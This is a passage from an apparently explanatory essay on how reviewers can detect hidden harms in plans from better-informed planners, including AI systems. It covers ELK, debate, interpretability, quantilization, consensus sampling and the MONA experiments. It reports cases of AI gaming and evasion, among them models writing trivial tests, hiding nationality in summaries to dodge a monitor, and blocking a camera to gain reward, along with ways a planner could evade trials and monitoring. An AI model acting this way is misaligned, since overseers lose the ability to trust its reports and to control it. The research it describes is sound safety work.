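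Real buyers are more trusting. Farina and Leccese (2025) note in *Hiding a Flaw?* that in experiments with a single relevant quality, senders often withhold bad news and receivers remain too optimistic about what was withheld. A formal review can correct for this by treating every blank on the form as the worst possible answer, but only for variables that have a box on the form.

### When the buyer doesn't notice the silence

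Milgrom's buyer has to be able to tell when information is being withheld. The daughter can tell with salt, because she notices when the figure is missing. The menu also has no figure for the food's effect on enzymes, but she doesn't notice because she never expected one.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2011), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games*, work out what a seller does in this situation. Their product has two qualities, and the buyer has thought of only one. To make this concrete, suppose the product comes in an ordinary or a premium grade, and either may contain an additive that makes the ordinary grade worse and the premium grade better. With made-up quantities, the purchases are:

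| Product | Buyer who knows about additives | Buyer who has never thought of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with additive | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary, no additive | 4 | 4 |
| Premium, no additive | 6 | 6 |
| Premium, with additive | 9 | 9, because the seller tells her |

A buyer who knows about additives learns everything, as with salt, but a buyer who has never thought of them evaluates each product as if it had none. The seller whose premium product contains the additive tells the unaware buyer about it and sells more. The seller whose ordinary product contains it certifies the grade, doesn't mention the additive, and sells 4 units instead of 2.

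Disclosure therefore works for the grade but fails for the additive, even in the same sale. A reviewer who always gets full answers about the variables on her list can't infer that planners are open about the others. But sellers lose their advantage once one premium seller mentions the additive, because the buyer can then ask every other seller about it. Reviewers who share what they learn should therefore become harder to mislead.

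### Can a reviewer plan for what she hasn't thought of?

The daughter might try adding a line to her list of possibilities for "something I haven't thought of". A theorem in Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) suggests why this doesn't capture her situation. A standard model lists every possible state of the world and describes what a person knows by which states she can rule out. As before, K(E) means that she knows E and U(E) that she is unaware of it. The theorem makes three assumptions about unawareness:

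- If she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- She can never know that she is unaware of E, so K(U(E)) is impossible.
- If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose she is unaware of E. By the third assumption, she is also unaware of U(E), so by the first, she doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E). But by the second, "she doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state, and people in a standard model know whatever is true in every state, so she does know that she doesn't know U(E). This is a contradiction, so nobody in a standard model can be unaware of anything.

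*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the contradiction by replacing the single list of states with a more general structure. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) questions whether this is necessary, arguing that the theorem doesn't establish its famous conclusion and that standard models may represent two of three notions of awareness perfectly well. The dispute matters little to a reviewer, because she can suspect a gap without knowing where it is.

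Suspicion still has some value, because it lets the reviewer ask an open question, such as what a specialist would want to know about this menu that she hasn't asked. This would probably prompt the dietitian who took the enzyme for granted to mention it, but the service with the juice contract would answer "nothing", as would an honest planner with a harmless menu. She could mark down every plan for the risk of a hidden danger, but this would penalise honest and dishonest planners equally, so neither would have a reason to say more.

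English insurance law has long dealt with this problem. Under the Marine Insurance Act 1906, a shipowner had to disclose every material fact the owner knew, whether or not the insurer asked. If the insurer later discovered an omission, it could cancel the policy. The Insurance Act 2015 gave businesses the easier option of disclosing enough to alert a careful insurer that it needs to ask more questions.

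The easier standard suits plan review, because the daughter needs only a hint that grapefruit affects some drugs. Li, Peitz and Zhao similarly distinguish policies that make consumers aware of a quality from policies that force a firm to disclose everything about it. In their model, mandatory disclosure makes unaware consumers better off, at least if it doesn't change whether the firm enters the market.

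A duty to disclose works only if someone might later discover an omission. A planner can also comply by disclosing more detail than the reviewer has time to read. If the nutrition service listed 5,000 true facts about the menu's chemistry, the daughter would need 83 hours to read them at one a minute. She could ask the service to rank the facts by how likely they are to change her mind. If it then put the enzyme near the bottom, it would be harder for the service to claim an honest mistake.

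### Training an AI planner to tell what it knows

If the planner is an AI system, a reviewer might train it to answer honestly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, explains why this is difficult. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might represent the theft internally while the people still see a diamond.

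The obvious approach, asking the AI about many episodes in which people know what happened and rewarding correct answers, would fully reward two different ways of answering. A "direct translator" turns what the AI represents internally into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the camera would believe, which gives the same answer whenever that person is right.

Human errors make this worse. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and get 200 wrong. The human simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches all 10,000 answers, while the direct translator matches 9,800. Training would then favour the human simulator, which fails when the reviewer needs help.

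Solving this would solve much of the problem of missing variables, because the reviewer's question doesn't have to name the variable. The daughter could ask, "Will this menu damage my father's muscles?" A direct translator that had information about the enzyme would answer yes, and she could reject the menu without learning any biochemistry. A human simulator would answer no, because that is what she would conclude herself. But her question does have to cover the harm. In 1930, an honest answer to "Will this refrigerator gas poison anyone in the kitchen?" would not have mentioned damage to the ozone layer.

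ARC considered many fixes and tried to imagine an AI that would defeat each one. For example, training could penalise complicated ways of answering, in the hope that direct translation is simpler than simulating a person. But if the AI's concepts are very unlike ours, translating them might be more complicated. In 2022, ARC awarded $274,000 in prizes for proposals from outside researchers, none of which was a complete solution.

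That standard is very demanding, since a fix that fails for some imaginable AI could still work on the ones people build. Researchers have therefore tested methods on real language models. In 2024, Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recover the correct answers. The best method closed 89% of the performance gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

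*MechELK* (2026) finds features inside a model that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, tests whether they affect the model's behaviour, and amplifies them. It identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a model, with access to the same internal states, to reveal what the main persona leaves out.

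*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the human simulator more directly. During training, the model sees evaluators of varying quality and learns how its answers should depend on that quality. In use, it is told to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. But no ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the model has to extrapolate, and it might extrapolate to the truth or to the beliefs of an unusually careful human.

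Other work trains models to report on themselves. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "introspection adapters", introduced in April 2026, which train a model to report behaviours it picked up during fine-tuning (additional training on a narrower set of examples). The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* reports that fine-tuning was the best way to increase honesty and that detecting lies was still hard. It also reports that models trained to admit errors became more likely to admit hidden objectives.

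This is real progress, and it shows that language models often contain knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers. But to score a method, researchers usually need to know the right answers already. Success on questions with known answers is weaker evidence that a method will work for effects no human knows. Mallen and Belrose's probes also scored lower on harder questions, which is a reason for caution.

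### Letting a rival name the effect

Another remedy is to reward someone for pointing out what the planner omits. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes this for AI. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each gets a reward only for winning. If one defends the diet plan without mentioning grapefruit, the other can win by bringing it up, and the daughter then knows what to ask a pharmacist.

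Economic theory gives some support to this. In 1986, Milgrom and John Roberts found that competition between interested parties doesn't generally make up for a decision-maker's ignorance, but it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Adding a second juice company, for example, wouldn't help the daughter, because both companies would lose by mentioning the enzyme.

The rival also has to know about the effect. A second copy of the same AI model has whatever knowledge the planner gained in training, which is a large advantage over human rivals. But it lacks what the planner has since learned from private data, such as the nutrition service's records about the seed, so the reviewer would have to give it the same files.

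Researchers have mostly tested debate by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The debaters saw the whole image and chose which pixels to reveal.

Later experiments used reading comprehension. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a story that the judge had not read, and compared this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that each quotation was genuine.

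| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Program seeing six pixels | 59.4% without debate | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% with one adviser | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% without help | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | 48% without help | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that selecting more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, so persuasiveness helped the truthful side more. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Judges were more accurate with debate than alone when only the debaters had the source text, but results were mixed when the judges had the same information and were just weaker reasoners. These findings are encouraging for plan review, where the reviewer's main problem is missing information.

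Experiments from 2025 had more mixed results. Salman Rahman and colleagues had people with strong prior beliefs judge claims about COVID-19 and found that debate improved their accuracy by 10% compared with a single adviser. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues told people that an AI was usually but not always right, and found that the simple review methods they tried didn't help overall. In one study, showing arguments for both answers did help when the AI was wrong.

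Joshua Engels and colleagues, also in 2025, measured how oversight changes as the AI gets stronger than its overseer. They compared strength using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91%. At that gap, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other oversight games. Debate was the best of the four, but succeeding about half the time is still weak protection.

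The reading experiments also gave the judge an advantage that a plan reviewer lacks, because the story contained the answer and a program could confirm the quotations. The daughter can look up a rival's claim that grapefruit blocks an enzyme, but to check a claim that a seed no one has published on makes patients faint, she needs an experiment, or at least the records.

### When the argument is too long to check

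A dishonest debater can hide an error in an argument so long that nobody can find it. The other debater may know the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters.

Factoring large numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose N is the product of two huge primes, and a debater falsely claims that no whole number from 2 up to the square root of N divides it. The rival can use a fast test to show that N isn't prime, but the test doesn't give the divisor, and the judge can't run it. The debater splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. The rival has to guess which half to challenge, then which quarter, and so on. After ten rounds, the chance that the remaining part contains the divisor is about one in a thousand.

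Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A "prover" breaks its claim into smaller claims, as before. Its opponent, the "estimator", gives each smaller claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then choose one of these claims and say whether its estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a human can judge.

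In the factoring example, the estimator can give each half a 50% chance of containing the divisor. A prover who doesn't know where the divisor is can't reliably show that either estimate is too high or too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

The main assumption, stability, is that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Long safety arguments can easily violate it. If an argument needs 1,000 independent steps to be true and each has a probability of 99.99%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%. At 99.9% per step, it falls to 37%. Few people could tell 99.99% confidence from 99.9%, so the planner would have to find a shorter argument or one with some redundancy.

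The protocol also needs a human who can judge the smallest claims correctly. If one of them is "this compound does not affect the enzyme", a judge with no relevant evidence can't tell from the debate whether it is true. A reviewer could therefore insist that every argument end in facts she can look up or test.

### Requiring a stated mechanism

Such a rule would make the planner explain how each plan works, using only established science or claims that someone can test separately. The reviewer would reject any plan that lacked this explanation.

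The tenth-century observer could learn a lot about the air conditioner this way. Wet clay jars already show that evaporation cools things. Pushing a piston quickly down a narrow tube can set fire to tinder at the bottom, which shows that squeezing a gas heats it. Pouring cold water over a sealed flask of freshly boiled water makes the water inside boil again, because liquids boil more easily at low pressure. Copper and iron plates in jars of vinegar can produce enough current to move a magnetised needle beside a coil of wire.

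With these facts, the observer could predict that one set of pipes would get cold and the other hot. Learning them might take days, but not the centuries it took to discover them. The original example is therefore less discouraging than it looks, because an observer who doesn't expect a machine to work may well understand it within a week if the planner is willing to teach.

But the planner chooses what to explain, and an explanation of why a plan works can be correct without covering the plan's other effects. Midgley's team could have accurately explained how a machine using CFCs cools a room, and a reviewer could have checked every step without learning that leaked CFCs damage the ozone layer.

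The rule is more useful if the stated mechanism must also explain the size of the benefit. Suppose the nutrition service claims that its menu will lower the father's cholesterol by 20% because it has less saturated fat and more fibre. Published estimates suggest that those changes would lower it by 8%. The daughter can ask where the other 12 points come from. They might come from the grapefruit, which raises the amount of statin in his blood and so strengthens both the drug's intended effect and its side effects.

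Selection favours hidden effects that raise a plan's score, and these effects leave a gap between the benefit the planner claims and the benefit it explains. The daughter can notice this gap without knowing anything about enzymes. Looking for the gap won't catch a harm that contributes nothing to the score, or an effect too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimates. A planner could also hide the gap by claiming a smaller benefit than it expects.

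An explanation may also consist of true statements that aren't the reason the plan works. After the protein experiments at Ginkgo, GPT-5 gave plausible reasons why its best mixtures worked, but nobody had yet tested those reasons. A reviewer can ask the planner to predict what will happen if part of the plan changes. For example, if the air conditioner works as its planner claims, it should stop cooling when someone replaces the narrow valve with a wide pipe. But testing the parts only one at a time can mislead, as it would have with the two proteins in the cloning study.

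The rule's main drawback is that people would lose useful things or wait a long time for them. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane explained how it relieves pain in 1971. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about exactly how they work. A strict rule would have kept both from patients for decades. Such a rule makes more sense for plans that could do widespread or irreversible damage than for ones that people can try on a small scale and stop.

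### Reading the planner's internal activity

An AI planner's knowledge is stored in its network, so a reviewer might find it there without asking a question. Interpretability researchers study how to do this using activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each piece of text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how to turn a model's activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model, V, writes a description of an activation h. A second copy, R, tries to recover h from the description alone. Training minimizes the difference between R(V(h)) and h, so V's descriptions have to contain useful information about the activation.

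This method comes closer than any questionnaire to revealing what nobody thought to ask about. When Anthropic used it to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. In a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents that had the method available did better than those that didn't. If an AI represented a conflict between grapefruit and statins while writing the father's menu, a description might mention it.

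However, the descriptions may be wrong. Training rewards V for helping R reconstruct the activation, and doesn't explicitly reward it for being accurate or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. A long plan also produces thousands of activations, so the daughter would need another program to pick out the worrying descriptions, and that program would need some idea of what counts as worrying.

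A planner may be unable to put some of its knowledge into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a set of internal representations that a model can report and reason with. Their technique picks out concepts the model is ready to mention, even if it never does. A much larger share of the model's processing is automatic. If a planner prefers an ingredient because of a pattern in that processing, as an experienced cook might without knowing why, the technique may not show the reason.

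In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey also writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

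This is urgent partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Many AI systems reason in text before they answer, and a reviewer can look there for things the final plan leaves out. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a planner can work out the effect of grapefruit without writing anything down, the reviewer has less to find unless she can read its activations.

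These methods also apply only to knowledge inside the model. An AI that designs a menu by looking up client ratings may have no representation of fainting, even if the service's files contain the evidence. An auditor who could search those files might find the seed's effect by comparing clients who ate the seed with those who didn't. When the planner is a company, its laboratory notebooks and complaint records may likewise contain warnings that no employee has put together.

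## Can harm be limited without knowing its mechanism?

A reviewer can limit harm to some extent without knowing its mechanism, by restricting how the planner picks a plan, how many people the plan reaches at first, and what happens when the results look odd. But every restriction depends on some other assumption, and a planner that knows more than the reviewer may be able to violate that assumption.

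### Choosing at random from the good plans

In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 plans were dangerous, and the risk rose to about 77% because the planner always submitted the plan with the highest score.

In a paper presented in 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed a rule called quantilization. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the rule starts with a trusted source of plans, such as the plans people would ordinarily propose, each weighted by how likely people are to propose it. A program ranks these plans by expected benefit and picks one at random from the best fraction, q. If q is 1, the program copies the source. As q approaches zero, it takes the best plan it can find.

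Let p(a) be the chance that the source produces plan a, and P(a) the chance that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer drops the plans outside the best fraction and scales up the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so P(a) is never more than p(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm from plan a, then

expected harm = Σ P(a) h(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) × the source's expected harm

The only condition on h is that it is never negative. Nobody has to calculate h or even think of it, so the bound covers muscle damage even if the reviewer has never heard of the enzyme.

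Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee gives a higher expected benefit. A rule that made some plan more than 1/q times as likely as the source does would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that plan. The best rule therefore raises the top plans to this limit and drops the others, which is quantilization.

In the example, the source is the pool of 10,000 plans, with an average risk of 0.0009. With q = 0.01, the program picks at random from the top 100, and the risk is at most 0.09. It would be 0.09 if all ten dangerous plans were in the top 100, but with the scores assumed earlier, only about seven are.

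| Rule | Upper bound on risk | Approximate risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random (q = 1) | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0 |
| Top 1,000 (q = 0.1) | 0.009 | 0.0086 | 1.8 |
| Top 100 (q = 0.01) | 0.09 | 0.067 | 2.7 |
| Top 10 (q = 0.001) | 0.9 | 0.36 | 3.7 |
| Always the top plan | None below 1 | 0.77 | 4.6 |

A risk of 9% is still far too high for most purposes. Quantilization can't make a plan safer than the source's average, and it gets a higher score only by allowing more risk.

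### What repetition does to the bound

The bound applies to one choice. If a reviewer approves ten plans, each picked from the top 100 of a fresh pool, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 50%. After 12 plans, the bound on the expected number of harmful ones is above one, so it no longer rules anything out.

Harm from combinations of steps is harder to limit. Suppose a planner builds a 40-step plan by picking each step at random from the better half of the available options. Each choice can make a given step at most twice as likely as it was in the source, but a particular sequence of 40 steps can become 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, times as likely. If the planner instead generates complete plans and picks one at random from the better half, no sequence becomes more than twice as likely. The planner should therefore choose randomly among whole plans, for much the same reason that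 a reviewer should judge the whole plan. Even then, separate plans can interact, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

### Is there a source to trust?

A hundredfold increase in risk is tolerable only if the source's risk is small. For breakfasts, people have a long record from which to judge that. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on the method, justifies relying on such records by assuming that people may forget to mention a danger in their instructions but won't often cause it themselves. The essay also points out that if the source's plans have large hidden benefits and harms that roughly cancel out, a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. If both can be arbitrarily large, only copying the source (q = 1) has a guarantee.

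There is hardly any record for new science. People in the tenth century never proposed air conditioners, so a quantilizer based on their plans would never pick one. Someone who wants new ideas might instead use an AI trained to imitate trusted people, but the imitation may be least trustworthy in unfamiliar situations.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain why in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A careful imitator that has never seen what people do in some new situation gives some probability to actions that no person would take. A planner searching for reward can then pick those actions while staying close to the imitator. They prove that if something simple and unprecedented happens, a planner can switch to a nearly reward-maximising policy while moving only slightly further from the imitator. The limit on how much further it moves doesn't depend directly on how much training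 data the imitator has. More data leave fewer simple events unprecedented, but the improvement is extremely slow.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral played a student and an AI agent played a teacher. The agent received reward when the student's replies sounded positive, but it had to stay close to what Mixtral itself would have written as the teacher. The tighter of two limits allowed about as much departure as a quantilizer that picks from the best one in 22,000 options. The agent still learned to stay silent much of the time, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the full reward. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who behaves like this, so the imitation had probably made strange behaviour more likely than it is among people, and the agent exploited the difference.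 The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that no computer could run, so the experiment supports only part of the argument.

One proposal is an imitator that asks for help. It considers several plausible models of the trusted person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. In a new situation the models disagree, so these probabilities add up to less than one. The remainder is the probability that the imitator hands the decision to a person. Nobody yet knows how to build a good practical version.

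*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies a similar idea to planning. Its agent considers enough theories of the world to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and plans for the worst of them. When it doesn't act on such a plan, it defers to a human mentor. If the true theory is among its theories and the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause any event from a very broad class, even an event its designers couldn't describe. But the mentor might cause one. For example, if the agent asked the daughter whether to serve grapefruit for the first time, she would say yes.

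### Using several sources when nobody knows which is safe

A reviewer who can't identify a trustworthy planner may still believe that most of the available planners are trustworthy. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use this to limit risk. Their method picks one of several AI models at random and has it produce an output y. It then asks every model how likely it was to produce y, and accepts y with probability

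(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

Here, s is the number of models the user assumes are safe. If the method rejects y, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. As with quantilization, the bound holds for every kind of unsafe output, including kinds nobody has thought of.

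Suppose the daughter asks three nutrition services for a menu and assumes that two are safe. The third has a reason to recommend the seed that makes people on statins faint, and has a 50% chance of proposing a particular menu that contains it. The other two each have a 0.1% chance of proposing that menu. If the third service proposes it, the method accepts it only about 0.6% of the time. The method would always accept a menu that all three services were equally likely to propose.

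The method works even though neither of the other services knows what the seed does. It fails for grapefruit if all three services consider it a healthy breakfast. It also rejects a valuable menu that only one service has discovered, which Kalai and colleagues accept because the "lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". A more practical problem is that even harmless language models may seldom agree, because they spread their probability over such different outputs.

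### What 300 clean trials can show

The reviewer can also try the plan on a few people first. If the true risk of harm is r per trial, the chance of no harm in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without an adverse event, the upper limit on the risk is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It reminds surgeons not to treat an operation as safe just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

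The rule requires no theory of the harm, but it needs a lot of trials. To lower the limit to one in a million, the reviewer would need about three million trials without harm. For a plan that can be carried out only once, such as releasing a new organism, the rule is almost useless.

The limit is also not an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, argues that the limit can mislead people who use it in later calculations, and that they should include what they already know. Three hundred trials without harm give the same limit for a new brand of orange juice as for an unfamiliar antibody, but nobody should consider the two equally safe. This advice is less useful when a variable is missing, because the reviewer may not know which past cases resemble the new one.

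Several kinds of harm can escape a clean trial:

- Some harms are too rare to show up among 300 people, like the liver failure that even a trial of 1,000 can miss.
- Some take longer than the trial. Three hundred refrigerators could have run on chlorofluorocarbons for ten years without anyone noticing damage to the ozone layer, which took decades to show.
- Others depend on scale. The same refrigerators would never have leaked enough gas to matter, however long people watched them, just as T2's one-litre vessel didn't behave like its factory reactor.

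The trials also have to resemble later use. If all 300 people in a trial of the menu take no statins, the result doesn't apply to the father. The trials are also not really independent if everyone lives in the same town and has the same diet.

A planner that expects the trial can break the assumption deliberately. The nutrition service could leave the seed out until the trial ended, or choose an ingredient whose effects build up over years. The 3/n rule would then apply only to the menu people ate during the trial.

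Selection can cause the same problem without deception. Suppose a planner submits 100 plans, each with a 1% risk of harm per use. Each has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without harm, so about five will pass. If the reviewer sees only those five records, she will trust them too much, so she also needs to know how many plans failed.

### Dosing rules after TGN1412

Medical regulators combine small trials with limits on the harm each one can cause. After the antibody TGN1412 injured six volunteers in 2006, the European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, issued guidance for first trials in people. The current version, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), requires a trial's sponsor to state how uncertain it is about the drug and how it will handle the resulting risks.

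Two of the precautions need little or no knowledge of the mechanism. The first is a low starting dose. TGN1412's starting dose was low compared with what monkeys had tolerated, which is reassuring only if people respond as monkeys do. For drugs with a very uncertain effect, developers now often start from the smallest dose they expect to have any effect in people, then raise it in steps, checking the results before each increase.

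The second is to treat one volunteer first and wait. TGN1412 acted so quickly that if the doctors had waited a day after the first injection, they would have injured one person instead of six, even without knowing anything about T cells.

Choosing a low starting dose takes some knowledge, because someone has to predict the smallest dose that will have an effect. Standard blood tests would have been a poor guide to that dose for TGN1412, because they did not reveal the drug's danger. The guideline also warns that with small doses, some of the drug can stick to the container or the infusion tube, so a volunteer may receive less than the doctors think. The apparent safety of the first dose would then be misleading.

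Other parts of the guideline are meant to help find the mechanism in advance. It says that a close match between a drug's target in animals and in people doesn't necessarily mean comparable effects, which is the inference that failed with TGN1412. It also recommends tests on human cells and particular caution with drugs that act mainly on people. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials*, the guidance also covers maximum doses, criteria for stopping, and reviews of the data as they come in.

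The rules work best against harm that is fast and common. If a drug injures only one person in six, the first volunteer will be fine five times out of six. In 2016, a first-in-human trial in Rennes, France, killed one volunteer and put five more in hospital. The volunteers became ill after several daily doses, so waiting a day after the first dose would not have been enough. *Guidance for early clinical trials changed following death* (Research Professional News, 2017) reports that investigators criticised how the organisers had conducted the trial but found that it had complied with the existing rules. The 2017 revision gives more attention to trials with repeated doses.

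### Containment, reversibility and monitoring

Precautions similar to those used for drugs apply to most other plans. Containment limits how far a plan's effects can spread. Reversibility means people can stop the plan and undo its effects. Monitoring compares what happens with what the reviewer predicted, so that people pause the plan when the two differ unexpectedly.

How well these work depends on whether the reviewer's gap in knowledge is like the sugar in the orange juice (a), the grapefruit (b) or the seed (c).

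| Safeguard | (a) Wrong value | (b) Known to science | (c) Known only to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Works if the barrier has enough margin | Works if the effect can't cross the barrier | Fails if the planner knows a way through |
| Reversibility | Works if someone notices in time | Works if someone notices in time | Fails if the planner chooses a slow or permanent harm |
| Monitoring | Works well, because measurement corrects the value | Works if the effect changes something people measure | Catches accidents, but a planner that knows the measurements can avoid them |

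Containment requires a model of how things escape. For example, a box with no wires running in or out would not have isolated the evolved circuits that picked up radio signals. The chance of an escape also accumulates over time. A laboratory with a 1% chance of an escape each year has about a 39% chance of at least one in 50 years. That risk may be acceptable for a chemical that becomes harmless as it spreads, but not for an organism that multiplies.

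Grapefruit's effect on the enzyme wears off within a few days of the last glass, but damage to the father's muscles may last longer. The effects of chlorofluorocarbons were far harder to reverse, because the gas already in the air stayed there for decades after governments agreed to control it. A reviewer can often find out how long a substance lasts, or whether anyone could recover it, without knowing what harm it might do.

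*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a way to keep an AI system within reach of a safe retreat. The system has a cautious backup policy and a harm budget, d. Before each action, it checks whether

harm so far + worst-case harm if it takes this action and then switches to the backup < d

If an action fails the check, the system switches permanently to the backup. This keeps the expected total harm below the budget as long as the worst-case estimates are true upper limits. A system that doesn't represent the enzyme could not produce such an estimate for muscle damage, so the method is much stronger for case (a) than for the other two.

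Monitoring can detect an effect that nobody has named. If the father's cholesterol falls much further than the daughter's model predicts, she has the same warning sign as when a planner claims more benefit than it can explain. She would see this sign even if the planner had understated the benefit. A pause would then give her time to find out about the grapefruit. Ammann's programme thesis for Safeguarded AI includes a similar safeguard, in which software checks whether new observations fit the mathematical model and a backup controller can take over from the main one.

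People must also take surprising readings seriously, because a real effect can look like a faulty reading, as the low ozone values over Antarctica did. But a monitor that compares many quantities will also raise false alarms. If each of 100 readings has a one in 740 chance of looking abnormal when nothing is wrong, about one round of measurements in eight will contain at least one false alarm.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

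If developers penalise an AI whenever a monitor raises an alarm, training may teach it to avoid the alarm instead of the bad behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind demonstrated this in *MONA* (2025) and tested a training method that avoids part of the problem.

An AI system trained by reinforcement learning tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. Ordinary training credits an early action with the rewards that come later:

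value of an action = immediate reward + expected later rewards

An action can therefore become more common because of an effect that nobody foresaw. If a menu-writing AI earned reward whenever clients' cholesterol fell, it could learn to serve grapefruit to people on statins without anyone knowing why that worked. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

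value of an action = immediate reward + how useful the overseer expects it to be

The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing the action's results. The AI can still learn long plans, but only through steps whose value the overseer can see in advance. The daughter would see no special benefit in grapefruit, so the AI would have no reason to prefer it to any other fruit.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments, giving both the same rewards within each comparison:

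- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on separate, high-quality ones.
- A language model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably or less favourably depending on the nationality, which the monitor didn't notice. With MONA, nationality had no noticeable effect, and the model did about as well as possible without using it.
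- In a simple grid world, an agent earned reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the task after one box. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box so that it could push both in. With MONA, it pushed in one.

In the loan experiment, nobody had to know about the coded summaries to prevent them. The models were small and are now old, and the language-model tasks had only two steps, so the results don't show how MONA would perform on a long scientific project. The benefit also disappeared when the overseer's judgement depended on results. When the researchers judged each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the hidden use of nationality came back.

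MONA removes a reason for the AI to exploit a missing variable, but the variable can still cause harm by accident. The AI might still serve grapefruit because the daughter considers fruit healthy, which would be an accidental case (b). MONA also can't stop a single harmful step that looks good to the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge. An AI that already has its own goal from earlier training might also pursue it, even though MONA gives it no new reason to.

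### What caution costs

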